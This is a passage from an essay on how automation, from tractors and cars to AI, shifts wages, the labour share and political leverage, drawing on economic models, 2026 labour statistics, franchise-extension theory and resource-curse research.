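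Votes and money did not always help, however. Miller, in *Book Review*, reprints a chapter by the historian George Ellenberg on the people whose living depended on working animals. In 1890, trades connected with livestock and work animals employed one in eleven American factory workers and tradesmen, though that figure includes butchers and tanners, who could do without working horses. Their lobby, the Horse Association of America, raised more than $70,000 in its first eight months. Before the association existed, the Department of Agriculture had called a conference on farm power in Chicago in 1919, where "horse men" and "tractor men" spent the first morning in separate meetings. The department agreed to study both kinds of power and declined to take a side, which in practice left the choice to farmers. Despite their political influence, the horse trades had no way to make anyone buy what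 they sold, and farmers chose the tractor.

The history is weak evidence that votes and land, even if they cannot keep a machine out, decide who gets compensation when it arrives. It fits that conclusion, but the groups differed in too many other ways. Carriage-makers lost their trade in the 1910s, when car factories were hiring, while tenants lost theirs in the Depression, when, as Holley points out, even the cities had stopped taking in large numbers of people from the countryside. Drivers had a skill that carried over to trucks. Black tenants faced discrimination from employers, lenders and courts, which would have hurt them even if they had been able to vote. White sharecroppers also lost their places, and many of them could not vote either, because they could not afford the poll tax that several Southern states charged.

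The most useful comparison is between tenants of similar standing. Depew, Fishback and Rhode list Black managing tenants, but not white ones, among the groups the AAA displaced. This suggests that race made a difference even among people with similar contracts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from being able to vote, since white tenants may also have had more savings, better land or a friend on the local committee.

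The programme's rules are firmer evidence because they show how the exclusion worked. Landowners helped to run the programme, tenants had a claim they could not enforce, and farm labourers had no claim at all. A document of the period in Teaching American History's *Black Cotton Farmers and the AAA* attributes this to the political interests behind farm relief. The Southern case supports the concentration argument's premise that people lose leverage when others no longer need their work. Many separate owners made the decisions, as they did when horses were replaced, but each landlord had nearly complete control over the families on his land.

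### How cars took over the streets

Motor vehicles also changed life for people who had never worked with horses, because drivers wanted streets that others already used. Before cars, most people in American cities regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Pedestrians crossed where they liked, and children played in the road. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) traces how this changed within about twenty years. Well over 210,000 Americans probably died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, and about three quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

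At first, the law mostly favoured people on foot. Juries tended to make the driver pay, regardless of who was at fault, and in 1906 the typical state speed limit for cities was 10 miles an hour. Drivers ignored such limits, so some campaigners proposed a governor, a device that stops the engine from driving a car above a set speed. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law that would have required every car to have a governor set at 25 miles an hour.

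Local car businesses campaigned against the proposal, which lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Cincinnati Magazine reports that opponents spent $7,365.50, from 2,200 donors including some large companies, while supporters spent $1,392.66, all from one manufacturer. Spending five times as much must have helped the opponents, but it probably doesn't explain why supporters won only a third as many votes as they had collected signatures. The Chamber of Commerce, the doctors' Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed the law. Opponents warned that visitors would avoid the city, and they pointed out that a governor was useless when a driver coasted downhill in neutral. Voters had a real choice, though they heard far more from opponents than from supporters.

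The petition still alarmed the car industry, which set out to change what people thought streets were for. "Jay" was an insult for an unsophisticated country person, and a "jaywalker" was originally someone who got in the way of other pedestrians. Motor clubs and car dealers applied the word to anyone who crossed the road in the wrong place. During safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians they were jaywalking, and in New York a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

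The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car maker except Ford, also started a news service. Newspapers filled in its forms about local accidents, and the chamber decided who was to blame and sent back statistics for them to print. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, who promoted the scheme, was saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate had noticed a new fashion for blaming 70 to 90 percent of accidents on jaywalking. In five large newspapers, Norton found the word in 119 articles from all the years up to 1922 and in 124 from 1924 alone.

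In Los Angeles, a traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to draft a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. The code required pedestrians to cross busy downtown streets at crosswalks. Where there was no signal, they had the right to stop traffic by raising a hand, but few used it because they did not believe drivers would stop. Police blew whistles at offenders so that passers-by would laugh at them. Other cities copied the code, and by 1930 most Americans accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars.

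Historians disagree about how far the public wanted this. Scott Bottles argues that people in Los Angeles chose the car over public transport. Norton gives more weight to the industry's campaign, but his own evidence suggests that its audience was receptive. The man who ran it for the Los Angeles motor club admitted that it was fairly easy to win support for pedestrian rules among people who already thought like motorists. Ford sold 15.5 million Model Ts in the United States between 1908 and 1927, according to the University of Virginia (2006), so a growing number of the people who had lost the use of the street as pedestrians regained it as drivers. Southern tenants got no comparable benefit when landlords bought tractors.

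As cars replaced horses, car-making became concentrated in fewer companies. Klepper counts 272 American car makers in 1909 and 9 in 1941. Ford and General Motors together made 38 percent of the country's cars in 1911 and more than 60 percent by the 1920s. With Chrysler, they made over 80 percent after 1930. Klepper attributes this concentration to research being more profitable for large firms. An improvement that saves $10 a car is worth $10 million a year to a company that makes a million cars, but only $10,000 to one that makes a thousand. The large firm can therefore afford more research, which lowers its costs further and leaves newcomers little chance of catching up. Only 15 firms entered the industry between 1923 and 1966.

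The campaign for the streets did not depend on this concentration. Dealers, motor clubs, taxi companies and competing manufacturers all took part because they all gained if people accepted that streets were for cars. Like tractor makers, car makers had no say over a machine after selling it, but the car industry influenced the rules for everyone who used the street, including people who had never bought a car.

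## When machines raise wages and when they lower them

A truck driver could deliver far more in a day than a man with a team of horses, so his employer could afford to pay him more. Capital has usually raised wages this way, by letting each worker produce more, but it does not have to. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo dismissed fears that the Industrial Revolution would hurt British workers, but by 1821 he had changed his mind, as Krugman recalls in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026).

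In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which uses hammers to explain why accumulating capital usually lowers its owners' returns and raises wages. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As hammers pile up, each one earns less for its owner, while the hands that can swing them become more valuable.

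The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap machines for workers. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, it is 2. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income and the number of machines per worker doubles. Wages rise in both cases, but workers' share of income rises to 75 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and falls to 51 percent if it is 2.

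Most estimates put the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that among the most advanced economies, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. They use this evidence to dispute Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, but since all these estimates come from economies in which machines needed people to run them, they think he will probably be right about the future.

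### A model with tools and robots

A small model shows what changes if robots can also work alone. People with tools and robots without people make the same product:

output = Ah·L^a·Kh^(1−a) + Ar·Kr

L is the number of workers, Kh is the capital they work with, and Kr is the capital in robots. Ah and Ar measure how productive each method is. The exponent a is the share of the first method's output that goes to workers, for which economists often use 2/3. Owners can put their capital into either method, so they keep moving it until both pay the same return. The wage follows in four steps:

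1. One more unit of capital adds (1−a)·Ah·(L/Kh)^a if people use it, and Ar if it goes into robots.
2. When these are equal, the capital behind each worker is Kh/L = ((1−a)·Ah/Ar)^(1/a).
3. One more worker adds a·Ah·(Kh/L)^(1−a), which is the wage in a competitive market.
4. Putting step 2 into step 3 makes the wage proportional to Ah·(Ah/Ar)^((1−a)/a).

With a = 2/3, the last exponent is 1/2. If Ar doubles while Ah stays the same, the wage falls to (1/2)^(1/2) ≈ 0.71 of its old level. If Ah grows 2 percent a year and Ar grows 10 percent, the wage each year is 1.02^1.5 ÷ 1.10^0.5 ≈ 0.98 of the year before, so it halves in just under forty years. To keep the wage steady, Ah would have to grow about a third as fast as Ar.

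The table follows an economy in which Ah is 3 throughout. All amounts are per worker.

| Capital | Robot productivity (Ar) | Wage | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 (not worth using) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 (just worth using) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 29% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.41 | 10.00 | 12% |

Between the first two rows, capital complements labour, and eight times as much capital doubles the wage. The third row has five times as much capital as the second, but all of the addition goes into robots, so the wage stays at 2 and the labour share drops. In the last row the robots get better, and owners convert about two thirds of the workers' tools into more robots. Total output rises by 63 percent and the wage falls by 29 percent. Extra saving would not restore the wage, because the new capital would also go into robots.

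The result depends on which kind of productivity grows faster. If Ah and Ar both double, the wage doubles too. A farm horse in 1950 could probably plough little more than one in 1910, so Ah hardly rose for horses. But people can learn to use new tools, including AI. Albrecht cites a study in which customer-support workers with access to AI resolved about 15 percent more issues an hour, and an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8 percent faster. Those are large gains in Ah, but they would have to continue every year to keep up with robots that improve at 10 percent a year.

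### Who owns the capital

If capital in the model grows to 50 per worker while Ar stays at 1, the wage is still 2 but the labour share is under 4 percent. Trammell and Patel expect something similar in the real economy. Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, they think a shortage of workers will no longer limit the use of extra capital. The capital share would then rise towards 1, and nearly all income would go to people according to what they own.

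Ownership is much more unequal than pay. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42 percent held no shares in 2022. If everyone's wealth were invested in the same mix of assets and all income went to owners of capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

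People hold very different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or running data centres. The assets most likely to gain are shares in AI companies, many of which small investors cannot buy. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. The essay attributes this rise mainly to the growing value of technology that outsiders find hard to assess. A large investor can pay experts to examine a start-up before buying into it, but someone with a few thousand dollars in a pension account cannot.

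Trammell and Patel expect the gap between rich and poor people to keep widening, because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn better returns on their savings. Rising wages used to counteract this. They propose a steep tax on capital, preferably worldwide. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment for underused workers, but having those workers is no advantage if the equipment can run itself.

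The measured ownership figures make it hard to believe that existing shareholdings would protect most people. The rest of the essay's argument depends on conditions, some of which it doesn't state. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several, including that people rather than AI systems continue to own the capital and that property rights survive at any scale. He agrees that extreme inequality follows if all the conditions hold, but doubts that they would.

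### How low the labour share could go

Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the labour share can reach zero in two ways. Either machines become perfect substitutes for people, or capital grows without limit and its income dwarfs wages. He thinks both are extreme cases, and that the capital share could easily rise from 30 percent to 60 or 70 percent and then stop.

For capital to grow without limit, it must always earn enough to cover its loss of value and still reward people for saving. Fast progress makes this harder, because a better robot next year reduces the value of this year's. Suppose a robot earns 30 percent of its price each year and savers want a net return of 5 percent. They keep investing if the robot loses 20 percent of its value a year, which leaves a net return of 10 percent, but stop if it loses 28 percent, which leaves only 2 percent. Albrecht is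 right that nobody can assume returns will stay high enough for investment to continue. But if capital's share of income stopped rising at 70 percent, it would still be roughly double the historical norm.

Perfect substitution is a demanding condition because it requires AI to replace people at the same rate in every task. A system that can do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists does not meet it. Even workers with and without a degree are imperfect substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution a little under 2. Some economists conclude that more AI would make people more productive, since a person who does the economics frees the AI for programming.

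This is comparative advantage again, and as with the horse, it does not guarantee that the work pays for the worker's upkeep. AI is also far easier to multiply than people, because raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, while starting another copy of a model takes minutes. Wherever AI is slightly cheaper, firms can soon have as much of it as they want.

Albrecht's better reply is to ask where the money goes when AI makes something cheaper. A firm that automates a task needs fewer workers per unit, but it can also charge less and sell more, so it may hire more people overall. Power looms reduced the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet textile employment grew for decades because people bought so much more cloth. When demand for the cheaper goods levels off, people spend the savings on something else. Americans spent most of their money on goods in 1929 and now spend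 about two thirds of it on services, where a larger part of each dollar goes to workers. Workers could move into services, while horses had no comparable new line of work.

Albrecht also finds that labour receives 67 percent of the value produced in the industries that use the most software and 55 percent in those that use the least. Software may not be the cause of this gap, because industries that buy a lot of it also tend to employ well-paid professionals. The software of the past few decades was also mostly a tool for those professionals, so the finding is little evidence of what happens when software can do their jobs by itself.

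### Goods that only people can make

The technology analyst Ben Thompson accepts Trammell and Patel's logic but thinks people will still prefer human company and things made by people even when AI can do every job, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Albrecht describes research that gives him some experimental support. People in it would pay about twice as much for a product if others could not buy it. The premium for exclusivity was 44 percent for artwork by people and 21 percent for artwork by AI. A taste for human-made art shows that some demand for human work would remain, but not that this demand would support most of today's workers.

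Trammell took up the question himself in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with an example that favours Thompson. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L the amount of human-made goods, and suppose people's satisfaction is

u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and machines keep making more of them. Prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit adds, which is 10·e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human-made ones. Multiplying each by its quantity gives the split of spending. With L fixed at 1:

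- When K is 1, people spend 9 percent of their money on human-made goods.
- When K is 5, they spend 52 percent.
- When K is 10, they spend 99 percent.

A mild preference for human work could in principle give workers nearly all income, because everything else would be so abundant.

Trammell does not expect this to happen, mainly because machines will make new kinds of goods as well as more of the existing ones. In the formula, machine-made goods lose their value because satisfaction from them can never exceed 10. Inventions raise that limit. People went on to invent cars and smartphones, for example, whereas an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that they would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on songs. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because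 companies kept introducing other drinks, though plenty of people still like it. AI could greatly speed up this kind of invention.

Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and people could spend that time on AI entertainment instead. If that entertainment is good enough, some people would skip a concert even if it were free. Other scarce things, such as natural beaches, would compete for the same money. Arts, entertainment and recreation together now account for 1.1 percent of American national output, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6 percent.

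Trammell concludes that people's taste for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it. His conclusion depends on inventions nobody has made yet, and Albrecht can point out that richer people have so far chosen more services with people in them. On concentration, however, the two are closer than they seem. Albrecht's lower limit for the labour share was 4.5 percent, and Trammell says he would worry about concentrated influence about as much if the share stayed below 5 percent. He adds that even a higher share might go largely to a few star performers.

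He leaves open what would happen to wages. They could rise even if labour's share of income were tiny, much as Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone, although the rest of the world earns far more in total. Wages could also fall to nothing if people stop wanting to spend their time on what other people make.

### What the figures for 2026 measure

The labour share in American nonfarm business fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and was 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as Phillips reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026).

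A broader measure divides all employees' pay and benefits by national income. By that measure, workers received 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they get less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits took a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The 52.8 and 49.6 percent figures come from different measures, so the gap between them does not mean that workers lost three points in three months.

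AI cannot explain most of this decline. In a November speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the fall to 2001. The share in nonfarm business has been between 54 and 57 percent in most years since 2010, and it fell to that range well before companies used AI on any scale. AI could account for at most part of the last few percentage points of the decline.

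Hourly pay was still rising in the third quarter of 2026, though more slowly than output per hour. Output per hour in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, while the labour cost of each unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Together these figures imply that hourly pay rose at a rate of about 2.9 percent before inflation (1.036 × 0.993 ≈ 1.029). A single quarter can mislead, and over the whole year productivity rose by a more ordinary 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

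The clearest sign of displacement is still the 16 percent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fields. But exposure does not always lead to displacement. Albrecht cites an early estimate that AI language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and those workers might lose their jobs, do them faster or be paid more. The evidence so far shows fewer openings for beginners in some occupations and a labour share that was falling anyway, but it does not show AI replacing workers across the economy.

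### Forecasts, and how fast they could come true

AI might hold down wages before it can do many people's jobs. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost every other part of the economy, especially housing and manufacturing. A data centre employs far fewer people than a factory or an office building that costs the same. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

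In the model's terms, capital is moving from Kh to Kr while many of the robots are still under construction. Krugman observes this shift in investment but is forecasting its effect on wages. The forecast depends on the money for data centres coming out of other investment, and the effect would be smaller if more of it came from extra saving or from abroad. Krugman also thinks a falling labour share increases the political dominance of the very rich, since this small group owns so much of the capital.

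Other economists expect larger changes. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel prize winners, signed a four-sentence open letter organised by Stanford University's digital economy lab. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They named both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards as possible results, and called for institutions to steer AI so that it "complements humans", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The letter shows that many leading economists take large-scale displacement seriously, but it is not evidence that displacement has begun. Because it describes only what may or could happen, people who disagree about how likely displacement is could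 all sign it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform the economy but expect people and organisations to determine how quickly. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work, which makes up much of many jobs. If they are right, Ar in the model would grow much more slowly than AI's test results suggest, and Ah would have longer to keep up.

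The tractor's history supports them on timing, since most farms that had a tractor in 1940 still kept horses or mules. But slow adoption delays displacement without ruling it out, and adoption may speed up. An office that still needs people to check AI's work and deal with clients is like a corn farm that kept its animals for the jobs the tractor could not do. The number of people it employs would be a poor guide to how soon it could manage without them.

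## How being needed gives people a say

An employer that could manage without its staff has little to fear from a strike. Suppose workers can stop 60 percent of a country's output for a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The strike then costs 6 percent of a year's output, and owners who expect it save money by agreeing to any concession that costs less. If machines do most of the work and workers can stop only 5 percent of output, a strike of the same length costs 0.5 percent of a year's output, and owners save money only by agreeing to concessions that cost less than that.

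The share s measures how much output stops, regardless of what the people who stop it earn. Electricians who maintain data centres might earn very little of national income and still be able to halt much of the economy. But only the electricians would have that leverage, and owners would have a strong reason to automate their work next. AI can also shorten a strike. If a stand-in system takes over after a week (0.02 of a year), even workers who can stop 60 percent of output can win no more than 1.2 percent of a year's output.

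These figures are upper limits. Owners would give up 6 percent every year only if they expected a strike every year, and strikers may well give in first because they go without wages.

### What governments need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same reasoning to governments, which need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the administration. The paper follows the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them. A government that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out orders, and every tax system depends on most people paying without being forced.

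AI could reduce each of these needs. A government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits instead of wages. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and surveillance could let the police stop a protest before it starts. AI could also draft laws, decide cases and do the work of officials who now use their own judgement when applying the rules.

Much of this might make life better. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such a state could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. But its citizens would have less power to change anything they disliked. A generous state income would not restore their leverage, because they would depend on the government for money instead of funding it through taxes, and it could threaten to cut them off.

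### Why promises of money were not enough

In the nineteenth century, many Western elites extended the franchise, or right to vote, to poorer people who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this with a model in which the poor can threaten revolution only during an occasional crisis. The elite would prefer to buy them off with money, but the poor know the payments will stop when the crisis ends.

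Some invented numbers show how this works. A poor person earns 50 a year. The highest tax the government can collect from the rich would raise that to 70. A revolution would give each poor person 60 a year from then on, because it destroys some wealth but lets the poor take the rest. There is a 5 percent chance of a crisis in any year. People value income a year from now at 90 percent of income today, so all future years together carry nine tenths of the weight in their decisions. When a crisis comes, the elite has three options:

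- If it offers nothing, the poor expect 50 a year and revolt to get 60.
- If it pays the transfer of 20 only during crises, the poor get 70 now but have a 95 percent chance of no transfer in each later year. That is worth 70 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 20 = 52.9 a year, so they still revolt.
- If it extends the vote, the poor are the majority and set the tax themselves. They expect 70 a year and do not revolt.

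The elite would much rather make temporary payments, but it gives up power because it would lose everything in a revolution. The poor are less likely to get the vote if they can threaten revolution often. With a 60 percent chance of a crisis each year, the transfers are worth 70 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 20 = 62.8, which is enough to prevent a revolt without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the period, got a welfare state well before it got full democracy in 1919.

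The division is less clear between these extremes. If crises come in 20 percent of years, the poor may accept a transfer today because they expect to get the vote at the next crisis, and that tempts the elite to delay extending the vote. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrects the proposition that separates the two cases.

Historians and economists also dispute the evidence. When Earl Grey introduced electoral reform to the British parliament in 1831, he said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson treat this as support for their theory, but in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, Osborne (2024) argues that they misread Grey and made other errors in presenting the evidence. Their case for the 1867 reform does not depend on Grey. That reform followed riots in London's Hyde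 Park and enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Even so, politicians may have extended the vote because their values had changed, because rival parties wanted new supporters or because the middle class pushed for it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women.

Another objection is that elites often had no practical way to buy off the poor. According to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, later research found that governments could not collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. If so, elites had less choice than the model implies.

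The model is about revolution rather than work, but it is still useful for thinking about AI. Displacement would make people poorer relative to owners, and in the model greater inequality makes revolution more attractive. But AI could also make revolution less rewarding. If better surveillance and weapons meant that the poor would get 45 a year by revolting instead of 60, they would do better to keep their current 50, and the elite would not need to offer them money or votes.

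The problem of promises applies to workers who are losing their leverage. An AI company might promise, while it still needs staff and public goodwill, to share its profits after full automation. Once it no longer needed either, it could break the promise with few consequences. By the model's logic, workers should use the leverage they have now to get a lasting say in decisions, and put less trust in promises of future income.

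The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back, but France introduced universal male suffrage after its 1848 revolution and removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850. In their later *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson mention many Latin American coups that the military carried out specifically to reduce redistribution.

### Motors, offices and the middle class

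The economist Roger Myerson (2026) suggests in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the growth of a literate middle class may also have helped democracy spread in the twentieth century. In the nineteenth century, motors replaced human muscles, while electric circuits carried information over long distances and made human brains more useful. This middle class grew as large organisations came to need many educated people to handle information and help make decisions.

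He expects AI to reverse the trend. During the covid-19 pandemic, people he calls "networkers" could work from home, receiving information over the internet and sending back reports, advice and decisions. "Caretakers" had to look after things in person. AI learns from examples of what human experts do with digital information, so in principle it could learn any job a networker does remotely. Companies and government departments could then grow larger while fewer people ran them, and many middle-class workers would have to move into caretaking jobs.

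Myerson suggests a possible link with democracy, but the dates support it only loosely. Working-class men became the majority of voters in British towns in 1867, long before most people worked in offices. His point about administration is stronger, because a minister who wants to do something illegal today needs the help of many officials, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. If AI did their work, the minister might need the help of only a few people.

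In Myerson's account, caretakers would keep some leverage because hospitals would still need nurses and cities would still need people to repair water pipes. Whether they keep it depends on how well robots can do physical work. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, expect robots to make employers less reliant on human labour and less responsive to workers' needs. They add that customers may come to depend on the robots' owners for goods and services. If so, ordinary people would depend more on owners who had less need of them.

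### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Every government still needs people to run it, but some get much of their money without taxing them. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth, more poverty and less accountable governments, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI will create similar incentives.

Their argument begins with why powerful organisations invest in people. Governments build schools and maintain honest courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Technology companies offer high salaries and free meals because skilled staff could leave for a competitor. If AI brings in the revenue instead, this spending no longer pays for itself. People might still want human teachers for their children, but a government that did not need educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

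Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine argue that as company taxes approach those levels, governments will have less reason to care whether citizens can earn a living. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices.

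Competition also weakens the comparison between AI and oil. An AI model can lose its value within months when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one, whereas an unused oil field keeps most of its value. Competition could also pass much of the gain from AI to customers. The comparison works best if a few companies or governments can keep competitors out.

Rulers who do not need their people's taxes have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in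 2010, and a small circle around the president controlled the oil money.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. A ruler who fears a revolt has a reason to spend on welfare even if he does not need anyone's taxes. Drago and Laine doubt this would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect most threats early and put down an uprising with cheap drones. They also point out that a ruler who shares money out of fear can stop when the danger passes, which is why the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model turn down temporary payments.

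### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Political scientists disagree about how far oil harms democracy. The usual explanation for the harm is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low, spend freely on supporters and buy the loyalty of the army. But many oil states might have been undemocratic anyway. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to rule this out by following countries over time, using data that go back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found that greater resource wealth went with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

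Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, ran the analysis again with the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. They found no clear oil curse before the 1970s, when a few foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the rate was more than twice as high in countries without it.

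Andersen and Ross also make a good point about Haber and Menaldo's method. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries did so faster. Looking only at the oil states shows their progress but not how much more there might have been without oil.

The size of the effect is less certain. In one version of the analysis, a large rise in oil income (one standard deviation, about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because they average autocracies, which oil helps keep in place, with democracies, which oil does not affect on average. They acknowledge they cannot prove that government control of the profits caused the change.

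If oil money helps autocrats, losing it should weaken them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, but this alone is weak evidence because many countries without oil also became more democratic in those decades. The better evidence is that the 36 countries' democracy scores followed the general trend among oil producers until the peak and were about 9 percentage points above it 15 years later. Government revenue also fell and pro-democracy protests became more common, as the theory predicts. Andersen, Hamang and Ross are cautious about cause and effect, since something else that happened around the same time could explain the change. The countries also remained much less democratic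 than those without oil.

Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and describes as robust the evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find the case weaker on close reading and think the effects vary by time and place. The narrower claim that oil money has helped autocrats since about 1980 has fairly good support. If the explanation for this is also right, the profits from AI should matter most to democracy when a government controls them directly. A government funded by taxes on private AI companies would depend on those companies, and its citizens might be no better off.

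### Norway, and countries that were already democratic

Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials and little corruption, long before the oil money arrived. Drago and Laine accept it as an exception and say that its wealth fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. They doubt that many countries could copy it.

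Other evidence suggests that Norway is less exceptional than that. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries, after the peak in its oil discoveries, with a weighted mix of countries that had similar histories but no comparable discoveries. Democracy scores were on average 8 percent lower than in the comparison group, but India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. A study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, described in the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing*, found that big oil discoveries helped leaders stay in power only where democracy was weak.

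The institutions a country has before the money arrives therefore seem to matter a good deal, which is encouraging for people in established democracies. Drago and Laine's comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo in *The Intelligence Curse* adds little to this. As a reader pointed out on the forum LessWrong, the two countries differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. Studies that match similar countries are more useful.

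Even the better studies test only part of the argument. Oil reduced the Norwegian government's need for taxes, but the government still gets most of its money from other sources. It also needs Norwegians to work, serve in the army and run public services almost as much as before. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive a large income its citizens did not earn, but it doesn't show what would happen if the government also stopped needing workers, soldiers and officials.

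### Votes without jobs

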